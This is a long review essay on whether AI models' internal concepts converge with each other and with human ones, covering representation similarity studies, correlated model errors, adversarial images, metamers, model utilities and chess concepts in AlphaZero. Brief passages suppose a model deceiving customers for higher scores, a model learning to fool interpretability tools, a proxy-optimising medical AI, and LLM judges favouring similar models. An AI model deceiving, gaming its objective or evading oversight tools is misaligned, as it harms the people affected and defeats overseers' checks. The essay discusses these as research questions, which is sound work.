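Human writing can't explain agreement between models that learn from something else. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models. Most specialise in molecules, materials or proteins, though a few are ordinary language models. Some take the positions of atoms and predict energies and forces. Others take a molecule written as a string of symbols, or the sequence of amino acids in a protein. The main measure of similarity was a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are close neighbours in both models.

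On small molecules, models that take strings agreed with models that take atomic positions, and the best pairs scored higher than any pair of vision and language models in Huh and colleagues' work. The string records which atoms are bonded, and the molecules were near their lowest-energy shapes, so the string nearly determines the positions. These molecules therefore come close to meeting the one-to-one assumption that photographs and captions violate. For proteins, models of sequence and models of structure agreed almost twice as strongly.

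Among the models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately also had representations closer to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Better models may be converging on the structure of matter, but shared training data could also produce this trend. The test materials came from a dataset called OMat24, which UMA and many of the others had trained on, and a model trained on OMat24 would tend both to predict its energies well and to resemble UMA. The trend also appeared within families of models as they grew, which is better evidence of convergence on the structure of matter because members of some of those families had the same training data.

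The models' training energies also have a common source, quantum-mechanical calculations. Nearly all of the materials models learned from calculations that use versions of a single approximation, known as PBE. If PBE gets some materials wrong, the models may make the same errors.

For familiar materials, models with different architectures but the same training data agreed more than models with the same architecture but different data, as the shared-training explanation predicts. Edamadaka and colleagues see convergence on physical reality in the overall trend, but they conclude that training data still limits current models of materials.

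One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations were only weakly similar to those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works for a narrow range of chemistry, since one of the other models does much better on a more varied benchmark. So even in physics, a model can be accurate on a limited set of cases without having the common representation.

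### Agreement where models fail

The researchers then gave the models larger, more complex molecules that were unlike most of the data the materials models were trained on. Almost all the models did poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information.

Edamadaka and colleagues compared pairs of models by taking each item's nearest neighbour in one model and checking how near it was in the other. For weak models on familiar materials, one model's neighbours poorly predicted another's. On the unfamiliar molecules, they predicted them well for most pairs, because the models had all lost much the same detail. On these molecules, the models also grouped by architecture instead of training data.

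Kapoor and colleagues tested image classifiers on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The early layers still agreed across models, but the deeper layers agreed less than on ordinary photographs, especially on the sets where accuracy was lowest.

Language models sometimes have more similar representations on problems they fail to solve. Usama and Chang called a problem hard if at most 4 of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least 10 did. CKA was 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones. The lack of a chance correction matters even more here, because there were only 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. Random vectors with 3,072 entries would score about 0.94 with the hard set's sample size and 0.93 with the easy set's, higher than the models did.

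The real chance levels are lower, but correcting for them could still reverse the order of the hard and easy problems. If chance were 0.75 on the hard problems and 0.50 on the easy ones, the corrected scores would be 0.59 and 0.66. The CKA result therefore isn't enough on its own, but neighbour overlap again supports it, with 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones, against a chance level of at most 0.05.

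The effect depends on the subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that few correct methods exist in mathematics, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They think that on hard problems in other subjects, the models spread their attention more evenly over the text and so end up with similar averages of it. The evidence for this is a correlation in six models.

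They also report that CKA falls from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer where a probe can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. They take this to mean that models read problems in similar ways but reason about them differently. That may be true, but the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with that fall.

Across the three studies, models sometimes agree more when they fail and sometimes agree less. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that models have understood their inputs, unless we also know that they perform well on those inputs.

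### The same wrong answers

Models can also agree on a mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often this happens beyond chance. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, they would choose the same option 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1)/3 ≈ 81.3% of the time. If they actually do so 91% of the time, their score is

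(0.91 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) ≈ 0.52.

The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. By this measure, language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for accurate models. It also found that models agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer or an architecture. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. One pair of closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time.

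In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose a different one.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract models that have little else in common. The answer key may also contain errors. If it were wrong on 10 of 100 questions, two perfect models would be marked wrong on the same ten, with the same answers, and score 1 on Goel and colleagues' measure. As models improve, flawed and misleading questions could make up more of their remaining errors, so the trend may overstate how much models' real misconceptions converge.

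Still, a model trained on human writing can learn human misconceptions, and other models trained on the same writing will probably learn them too. Adding more models then makes people more confident without making them more likely to be right. We also can't rely on one model to catch another's errors, since Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

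### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can do exactly the same thing and still differ inside, so the structure of a task does not determine how a network represents it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants. A small network drew each picture by turning the position of every pixel into a colour, and the site mutated the networks that visitors chose. One of the resulting pictures looks like a skull.

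Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to produce the same colours. The two skulls look identical. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's layers show a patchwork of patterns, with symmetry appearing only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it distorts the whole face.

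They call the patchwork a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do work that one piece could do, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They think large models may have the same problem. For example, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but three times gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This suggests that its arithmetic depended on what it was counting, although wrong answers alone don't show what happened inside the model.

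The skulls show that how a network learns can greatly affect its internal representations, even when its architecture and output stay the same. But drawing one picture is a narrow task, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that must perform many tasks. Visitors also chose which pictures survived, so the evolved network's tidy parts may partly reflect human taste.

Kumar and colleagues' worry matters for alignment even if large models converge. Two models could both have a fractured concept of consent, with one piece for surgery and another for sharing someone's photographs. A direction found in medical examples might then transfer perfectly between the models but fail on cases about photographs in both.

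### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares capable learners that have different architectures and no human-produced data in common. The models of matter come closest to avoiding shared human-produced data, but people chose the materials and the approximation used to calculate the energies. Li and colleagues' world models used vision networks trained on photographs taken by people, and all of their predictors had the same design.

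A better experiment would put several learners in the same surroundings but give them different architectures, objectives and sensors, such as a colour camera, sonar and touch. None would receive captions, human writing or photographs composed by people. Researchers would compare how the learners represent the same events, using untrained copies and shuffled events as baselines. They would also test individual concepts, since a high overall score could hide disagreement about any one of them. If agreement disappeared, researchers could restore the shared sensors, architecture and objective one at a time to see which the agreement depended on.

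Running this test in a simulation would be cheapest, but a simulator's code already divides its world into things like ropes and walls, so the learners might converge on the programmer's concepts. Training them in the real world would avoid this problem but cost much more. The most capable general-purpose models today all learned from human writing, and it isn't clear how to build a comparable model without it.

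If very different learners all developed concepts like "object" and "container", this would be good evidence that the world leads learners to those concepts, but much weaker evidence about "consent". To test whether the same is true of "consent", the learners would have to live among people and watch what they do, without reading what people write about it.

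## Whether the shared concepts are human ones, including moral ones

Even learners that lived among people and watched them could form different concepts from theirs. To find out whether the concepts models share are human ones, researchers have to compare models with people as well as with each other.

Poor agreement between two models limits how well both can match people. Suppose we record how similar people find every pair of objects in a collection, do the same for two models, and compare the three lists by correlation. If each model's list has a correlation of 0.9 with the people's list, the models' lists must have a correlation of at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62 with each other. So if two models correlate at only 0.3, at least one of them can't correlate above about 0.81 with people. But perfect agreement between models doesn't show that they match people, since two identical models could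 both have a correlation of zero with the people's list.

### Picking the odd one out

Psychologists can study which similarities matter to people by showing them three objects and asking which is least like the other two. The question doesn't mention size, colour or use, so the choices reveal which properties people rely on. In one dataset, about 12,000 people made 4.7 million such choices online, based on photographs of 1,854 everyday objects.

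Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same trials to two older models. ChatGPT-3.5 received a description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs.

The 4.7 million trials cover less than half a percent of the possible triplets, so the researchers needed a way to generalise from them. They gave each object a list of weights, one for each dimension, with none negative and most close to zero, and adjusted the weights to predict the choices. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights on each dimension. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "food", and a cat has the weights (2, 0), a hen (1.5, 1) and a carrot (0, 2). The cat and the hen have a similarity of 3, the hen and the carrot 2, and the cat and the carrot 0. Raising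 e to each similarity and dividing by the sum of the three results gives the chance that someone will pair those two objects. Here people should pair the cat with the hen, and call the carrot the odd one out, about 71% of the time.

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that earlier work had found for people. Most were easy to name. Forty-two of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of ChatGPT's had a correlation above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. The researchers also counted 38 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but for this they only required a correlation of 0.2, which leaves 96% of the variation in one dimension unexplained by the other. Sorting objects into 18 broad categories by their weights on the dimensions was 83% accurate for ChatGPT and 78% for Gemini, compared with 87% for people.

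People had dimensions for red, white, black, tubes and grids that neither model had. The models had finer categories of goods, such as vegetables, headwear and frozen treats, where people mostly used "food" or "clothing".

The test measures how much a property affects choices when nobody says which properties to consider, so it doesn't show that the models lacked the concept "red". People have the concept "vegetable" even though it isn't one of their 66 dimensions, and Du and colleagues report that telling a model which property to attend to can bring its choices closer to people's. If a model gives a concept little weight in these comparisons, that may not matter to a designer who wants to find the concept inside the model. But it would matter if the model had to decide for itself what a vague instruction was about.

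A model that answers like a person does not necessarily have human-like similarities at the layer a researcher examines. Du and colleagues measured similarity in two smaller open models, using both the models' answers and their internal vectors. For Qwen2-VL, which processes images and text, similarities based on the answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's judgements of 48 objects, while those based on the vectors had a correlation of only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The Qwen2-VL vectors came from the part that processes images, so later layers may well be closer to the human arrangement.

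### Too much appearance or too little

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares the same human judgements with those of VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so the researchers inferred its choices by treating the two images in each triplet whose vectors had the largest dot product as the most similar pair. They did this for 20 million triplets and extracted 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

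Two raters then judged whether each dimension concerned what things are or how they look. The human dimensions mostly concerned what things are. Far more of the network's dimensions concerned appearance or a mixture of the two, and the same was true of four other networks.

Image classifiers relied more on appearance than people do, while ChatGPT and Gemini relied on it less. Both kinds of model seem to rely more on whatever their training emphasised, as we would expect if convergence depends on shared training. This also suggests caution about agreement among models of one kind, since five image classifiers could agree very well while all of them relied too much on texture and colour.

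When Mahner and colleagues compared the network with people directly, they found that its dimensions only approximated the human ones and were less consistent than we would expect if each stood for a single property. Their other tests had made the dimensions look more human. They used an image generator to make pictures that scored as high as possible on a dimension, and the pictures fitted the label people had given it. They also changed the colour, shape or background of images, and the scores mostly moved as expected. Suppose an "animal" dimension also responded to cages, because photographs of animals often include them. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring pictures would see animals and probably never think to try an empty cage.

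Some human knowledge may be hard to get from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. Models without sensory experience matched people on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, but not on features that depend on them. This is mildly encouraging for concepts like "promise" or "fair", but less so for "wellbeing", which depends a good deal on what pain and comfort feel like.

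Human concepts of objects, at least, have a common structure that AI models could match. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgements of pictures and of language converge, and that models based on large language models account for them best.

Training on human judgements can narrow the remaining gap. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a "teacher" model that was trained on people's odd-one-out choices and then used to adjust the representations of other vision models. The teacher predicted 61.7% of people's choices. Guessing would give 33.3%, and no model could exceed about 66.7% because people disagree with one another, so the teacher covered 85% of the range between guessing and the maximum. All the adjusted models also matched people more closely. This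 is useful to designers, but it doesn't support the argument from convergence, because the models needed human judgements to get there.

### Fit to brain activity

If models and brains represent the same world, models that are more capable or learn from more kinds of data should fit brain activity better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that bear on this prediction. All of them used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of activity in small regions of the brain.

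Most of the studies give a person and a model the same story or pictures. The researchers then fit a linear rule that predicts each brain region's response from the model's vectors, and test the rule on stimuli they held back. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is called the brain score.

Several studies found that larger models score higher at predicting brain activity. Antonello and colleagues found that the score rises with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. But larger models usually have wider vectors, which give the linear rule more numbers to predict from, whether or not those numbers are meaningful. When Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained copies of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on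 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, already fit brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions, so greater capability beyond that point added little to the fit.

The evidence on multimodality is more favourable. Models trained on several kinds of data, such as images and text, generally fit brain activity better than models trained on only one. The benefit varies by brain region. One study found it in language and social areas but not in visual ones.

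López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic representation hypothesis, though not uniformly. That seems a little generous on the question of scale, where researchers disagree about whether the basic measurement is sound. The review is also qualitative, and the studies it covers use different models, stimuli and corrections, so counting how many agree wouldn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

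A good brain score is also a weak test of whether a model has a particular human concept. If a brain region responds strongly to faces and weakly to everything else, any model that separates faces from other things will predict that region's responses fairly well, even if it doesn't distinguish a happy face from a fixed grin as people do.

### Changes chosen to fool a network

All of these comparisons use ordinary objects, sentences and films. A model can match people on nearly all ordinary inputs and still make serious errors on inputs chosen to cause them. The standard examples are *adversarial images*, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them, such as by labeling an apple a "toaster".

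Such small changes are effective because there are so many pixels to change. Suppose a network takes a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and its score for "toaster" is a weighted sum in which every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.005 at random moves the score by only about 0.02, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Someone who knows the weights can instead raise the numbers with positive weights by 0.005 and lower the rest by the same amount. Every change then raises the score, by about 7.5 in total. This is almost 400 times the effect of the random change, although both altered photographs are equally far from the original.

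Real networks are not simple weighted sums, but they often behave somewhat like one over small changes to the input. Testing on more photographs doesn't remove the problem, because even a million ordinary photographs would almost never contain a change whose 150,528 signs all matched those of the weights. A concept can therefore match the human one almost perfectly on typical cases but not on cases that someone has optimised.

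In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to close this gap with a classifier that receives the same image at several resolutions, from fine to very coarse, and has to give consistent answers across them. A tiny change to the fine pixels tends to average out in the coarse versions, so an attacker has to change something larger. The changes needed to fool the classifier often looked meaningful to people. For example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white parts as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes.

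That result didn't fully hold up, so it is weaker evidence that a fairly simple design change can give a network more human concepts. Jie Zhang and colleagues soon found that the design had largely kept standard attacks from finding the classifier's weaknesses, and that attacks adapted to it could still fool the classifier most of the time. The meaningful changes remain interesting because ordinary classifiers rarely produce anything like them, but they don't show that the classifier and people agree about what a mountain is when images are altered to fool the classifier.

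### Inputs a network can't tell apart

Adversarial images look the same to people but produce different responses in a network. The opposite failure occurs when a network responds the same way to two inputs that look completely different to people. Vision scientists use the word *metamers* for physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

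The researchers took a photograph of, for example, a dog and recorded the activations it produced at one stage of a network. They then gradually adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. Information lost at one stage can't reappear later, so all the later stages also treat the two images alike, and the network calls both a dog. The researchers accepted an image only if its activations matched far better than those of random pairs of photographs and the network gave it the same label as the original photograph.

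They then asked people to put each image into one of 16 categories. People easily recognised metamers from the early stages, which still closely resembled the original photograph. They did hardly better than guessing on metamers from the late stages of ordinary networks, many of which looked to them like noise. The result was the same for networks trained on much larger datasets and for networks that learned without labels. Networks that recognised spoken words also identified words in sounds that people heard only as noise.

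The late stages of a network that sorts photographs correctly can represent a dog and a patch of noise almost identically. Ordinary tests don't reveal this because they use ordinary photographs, which include nothing like the noise. This is a serious problem for the idea that such a network has our concepts.

Feather and colleagues also tested *adversarial training*, in which a network is trained on adversarial images with the correct labels. Metamers from networks trained this way were much easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as real photographs. Training on random changes of the same size didn't help. But resistance to attack didn't explain how recognisable the metamers were. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the two were not significantly correlated. In another comparison, two modified networks were equally resistant to attack, but the one that smoothed its internal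 images before shrinking them had far more recognisable metamers.

Brain scores, which measure how well a network predicts brain activity, were no better a guide to whether people could recognise its metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the two had no statistically reliable relation. Three of the first five networks tested were among the four best at the time at predicting activity in the brain's visual areas, and people couldn't recognise the metamers from their late layers either.

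### When other models do predict people

The metamers are also the best evidence so far that agreement between models is informative about people. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which usually recognised the same ones that people did and failed on the rest. The correlation was strong for both vision and sound.

Much of the difference between a network and people was peculiar to that network. One network's "dog" included one kind of noise, another's included a different kind, and what they shared was closer to the human concept. People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can test this directly, because making a metamer for someone would require access to all the connections in their brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that the peculiarities are unavoidable, since changes to training and design removed many of them.

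A designer could use this by requiring several models to agree. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested a version of the idea by matching a single image to several networks at once. This generally made the metamers more recognisable, but not with transformers. Groups of ordinary transformers gave images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Groups of transformers trained to resist attack gave natural-looking images that still scored low for recognisability. That is arguably worse, because a natural-looking image gives a person less reason to be suspicious.

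Combining models filters out errors they make independently. Suppose three models each wrongly accept 10% of a set of strange images as dogs. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of the images will pass all three, but if the errors have a common cause, up to 10% will. An "animal" dimension that also responded to cages would be a shared error, since any network trained on similar photographs could learn it. Language models that repeat the same human misconception are another example. Agreement is therefore most useful for ruling out peculiarities of a single network and least useful for ruling out errors the models learned from the same source, which for moral concepts is nearly always human writing.

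### Preferences that grow alike

Research on values has concentrated on what models prefer. In the best-known example, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes, each described in a sentence or so, and checked whether the choices fitted a consistent ranking.

They gave each outcome a utility with a mean and some random variation, following a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in the 1920s. The chance that a model prefers outcome A to outcome B is then

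P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where μ is an outcome's mean utility, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.2 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. Once each model has a list of utilities for the same outcomes, two models can be compared by how similar their lists are.

More capable models made more consistent choices, and their utilities were more alike. Some had objectionable preferences, such as valuing human lives differently depending on the country. If this is right, models are converging on something most people would reject.

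Shared training could also explain this convergence. Developers use similar text and similar kinds of human feedback, and more capable models may have been trained on more of both.

The forced choices are a bigger difficulty. A model that would otherwise rate two lives equally has to pick one, so a slight preference for an option's wording or position becomes a difference in utility. That difference can look dramatic when converted into lives. If doubling the number of people saved adds only 0.1 to the utility, a gap of 0.3 between two countries means that one life in the first is "worth" eight in the second. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the values language models seem to express can change a good deal with the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues found enough consistency that the preferences are unlikely to be all noise, but any one exchange rate between lives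 is much less certain than the general trend.

### Moral concepts inside models

Very little work compares directions for moral concepts, such as "wrong" or "unfair", across separately trained models and also checks them against human judgements. The transfer experiments described earlier come close with truthfulness, toxicity and flattery. But they test whether a direction from one model has the expected effect in another, and both models could make the same mistake about what counts as flattery. López-Cardona and colleagues mention one experiment on moral data and the brain. Meek and colleagues trained language models further on moral reasoning, or directly on brain recordings, and neither consistently improved the models' fit to brain activity.

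A proper test would need cases that separate the moral concept from the features that usually accompany it. In ordinary text, wrong acts are mostly also illegal, upsetting and described in angry language, so a direction fitted to such text might respond to the anger instead of the wrongness. The test cases should include calmly described cruelty, harmless acts that disgust people, and kind acts that break the law. Researchers could fit a direction in each of several models, translate between them, and check whether the models still agree with each other and with people on these cases.

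Human disagreement complicates the comparison between models and people. If 70% of people think it's wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings, no model can match a randomly chosen person more than 70% of the time on that case. A model would represent people's views better by predicting the split. Two models that both assign 100% probability to "wrong" would agree perfectly but misrepresent what people think. The choice of which people to ask also matters, more for views on abortion than for concepts like cats and carrots.

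### Knowing what is good and caring about it

Even a perfect match with human judgements would only show that a model can tell good from bad. A successful swindler understands honesty very well, because he has to know what will pass for it. Philosophers call someone who makes moral judgements but is unmoved by them an amoralist, and disagree about whether such a person is possible. Some think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. On that view, the swindler only knows which acts other people call wrong. That view may be right, but it doesn't make an AI any safer, because a model could still sort every case as people do without being motivated by the result.

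A model with hardly any concept of harm might still behave well in most conversations by refusing every request that contains certain words. The preferences in *Utility Engineering* are evidence about what models favour, not about which concepts they have. A model that values lives differently by country could have exactly our concept of fairness and be able to explain why those valuations are unfair.

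To study motivation, researchers need situations in which doing the right thing conflicts with another goal the model pursues. Suppose a model earns a higher score in a simulated business by deceiving customers. It might label the deceptive plans correctly 98% of the time and still choose them in 40% of cases. Researchers could then strengthen the direction for "dishonest". If the model only condemns the plans more strongly, the direction affects what it says about honesty. A drop in how often it chooses those plans, despite their higher scores, would show that the direction also affects its behavior.

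## Whether agreement should persist far beyond human capability

Even if strengthening the direction for "dishonest" stops today's model from deceiving customers, its developer will still train a more capable successor. The successor may understand business far better than any person does, and its concepts may be different.

Asking whether a human concept persists combines three questions that can have different answers. We can imagine a medical AI that diagnoses infections better than any doctor.

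- **Readability.** Can a probe still find the human concept inside the system? The AI may have a direction that tracks whether a patient has a fever.
- **Use.** Does the system still decide by the concept? The AI may choose treatments by a finer pattern of immune signals, so that changing its estimate of the fever would change nothing it does.
- **Translation.** Can people learn the concepts that the system has and they lack? Doctors might come to understand the new pattern, or it might involve more quantities than anyone can keep in mind.

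If the concept "fever" can be read from the AI but the AI doesn't use it, it can still trigger an alarm, but it would be a poor goal until the AI planned with it. If doctors can learn the new pattern the AI uses instead, they can restate what they want in terms of that pattern. The worst outcome is a system that no longer uses human concepts to make decisions and whose new concepts nobody can learn.

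### Why human concepts might last, and why they might not

Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows. A more capable system will presumably take on more tasks, which is one reason to expect agreement to persist. According to the theory of natural latents, an accurate old summary can also still be calculated from an accurate new theory. Any system that works with people has to predict them, so it will need some idea of what they mean by "fever" for as long as they talk about fevers.

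These are better reasons to expect that human concepts will be readable in a more capable model than to expect that the model will use them. A marine biologist who knows that sailors once counted whales as fish could sort animals exactly as the sailors did, but she uses a better category to predict how a whale breathes.

Narrow goals also threaten agreement, and Huh and colleagues themselves expect that a narrow system may do better with a shortcut. If training rewards the medical AI only for short hospital stays, it could base its decisions on a concept of "ready to leave" that includes patients too confused to object.

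Strong optimisation can cause problems even if the concept never changes. Suppose an AI scores plans by how good it thinks they are, and the plans' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score equals the true value for 999 plans in every 1,000, but for the remaining one it also includes a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Across all plans, the scores still correlate at 0.95 with the true values.

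If the AI picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans, there is a 1% chance that any of them has an error, and the chosen plan has a true value of about 1.5 on average. Among a million plans, about 1,000 have errors, and the highest score among those is about 33, compared with about 4.9 among the correctly scored plans. The AI therefore picks a plan with an error, whose true value averages about 0.3, which is worse than when it searched only 10 plans.

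The example assumes that the errors can be much larger than the real differences between plans. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1, the AI would usually still find a very good plan. So the size of the rare errors matters, and a test on typical cases provides little evidence about it.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Chris Olah, who led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks, drew a curve showing how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he stressed was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

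The curve starts high, because the coefficients of a very simple model, such as a linear regression, are easy to read. It then drops as models become more complicated. Olah thinks this is because these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused approximations instead. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer and the curve rises again. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Around human-level performance, he expects the curve to fall again as models use concepts that are just as crisp but alien to us.

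The essay's evidence covers only the rise. The final fall was a hypothesis about systems that did not exist in 2019. A program can also be above human level in one subject and below it in another, as when it beats everyone at chess but cannot describe a photograph. So if the curve is right, we should expect it to turn down at different times in different subjects.

Hubinger suspects that the curve falls only because it assumes an unaided human reader. With an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person with AI assistants, he thinks interpretability might keep rising or level off. The assistants would then be translating successfully, but the system would still have stopped using human concepts, and people would depend on the assistants to explain the new ones honestly.

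Agreement would also fall less steeply where human concepts are already the best available. It is hard to imagine, for example, what a better mathematician would use in place of the counting numbers. Developers could try to reduce the fall by rewarding a model during training for reasoning in terms people can follow, but Olah and his coauthors warned that a model trained to look right when examined with an interpretability tool may learn to fool the tool.

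### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the likely continuations. Together they play better than any person. People invented chess, but AlphaZero learned how to play it without any record of human play, so any human concepts inside it are much better evidence for the first two steps of the argument from convergence than those inside a language model.

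McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many such concepts. They took some, including human ideas such as king safety and mobility, from the formula that an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, uses to evaluate positions. They wrote another 116 themselves, including ones for forks and pins. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer of the network and at many points during training.

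Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position from the network's inner layers. They began to improve after about 16,000 of the million training steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe of the tenth of the twenty layers explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's evaluation, and accuracy levelled off at around 128,000 steps. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the board itself, which means that the network had partly computed them. A second training run gave very similar results.

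Readability therefore rose with skill and, for most concepts, didn't collapse afterwards. Threats and the difference in material (the pieces each side has left) were exceptions. In well-trained networks, the probes for them did best at an early layer and much worse at later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a different kind of network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. The paper describes this as a drift toward alien representations.

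That description may be too strong. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 might add 60 and 42 and write down 102. A probe that examined only the last step would not find 42, although the calculation used it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may similarly use information about threats on the way to choosing a move and then not retain it, or may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. In either case, only a concept that fades as networks get stronger, rather than from layer to layer within one network, would support the falling part of Olah's curve.

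### Does AlphaZero decide by them?

To study how the network used human concepts, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its estimate of who was winning from those concepts alone. When they used only the number of pieces of each kind, the weight for each piece settled close to the value that beginners learn, such as about five pawns for a rook. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000.

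Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached similar conclusions before seeing the other results, by studying 100 games from each of several matches between earlier and later versions of the network. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the next improvement came mostly from better handling of king safety.

These results make it likely that AlphaZero chooses moves using something close to the human concepts, but they don't prove it. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with a concept. The direct test would be to change the part of the network that seems to encode the concept and see whether the move changes, but they warn that this may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. They also probed only the network, and much of AlphaZero's strength comes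 from the search.

The training runs diverged where chess allows several good moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave about 90% of their preference to the Berlin Defence, while the other two favoured a pawn move, 3...a6, almost as strongly. Experts consider the two replies about equally good. Material and king safety may have appeared in every run because a player can hardly do without them. If moral concepts are more like the choice between these two replies than like material and king safety, we can't count on a capable system to arrive at ours.

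### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They began with positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a direction along which the preferred line scores higher at every step. For example, if the preferred line leads to the vector (5, 2, 1) and the rejected one to (3, 2, 4), the direction (1, 0, 0) scores them 5 and 3, so it separates them using a single entry. The actual vectors have thousands of entries, and Schut and colleagues searched for a direction that separated many lines using as few entries as possible.

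They then kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if positions illustrating it helped another AI that lacked it play such positions better. It was new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one example, White's queen and rook are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn with the rook and attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

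Four of the world's best grandmasters, including former and current world champions, solved puzzles built around such concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved more puzzles. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* reports that all four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points, with 12 to 16 puzzles in each phase. A gain of 6 points on 16 puzzles is one extra puzzle. Because the researchers taught all four players, we don't know how much they would have improved through practice alone.

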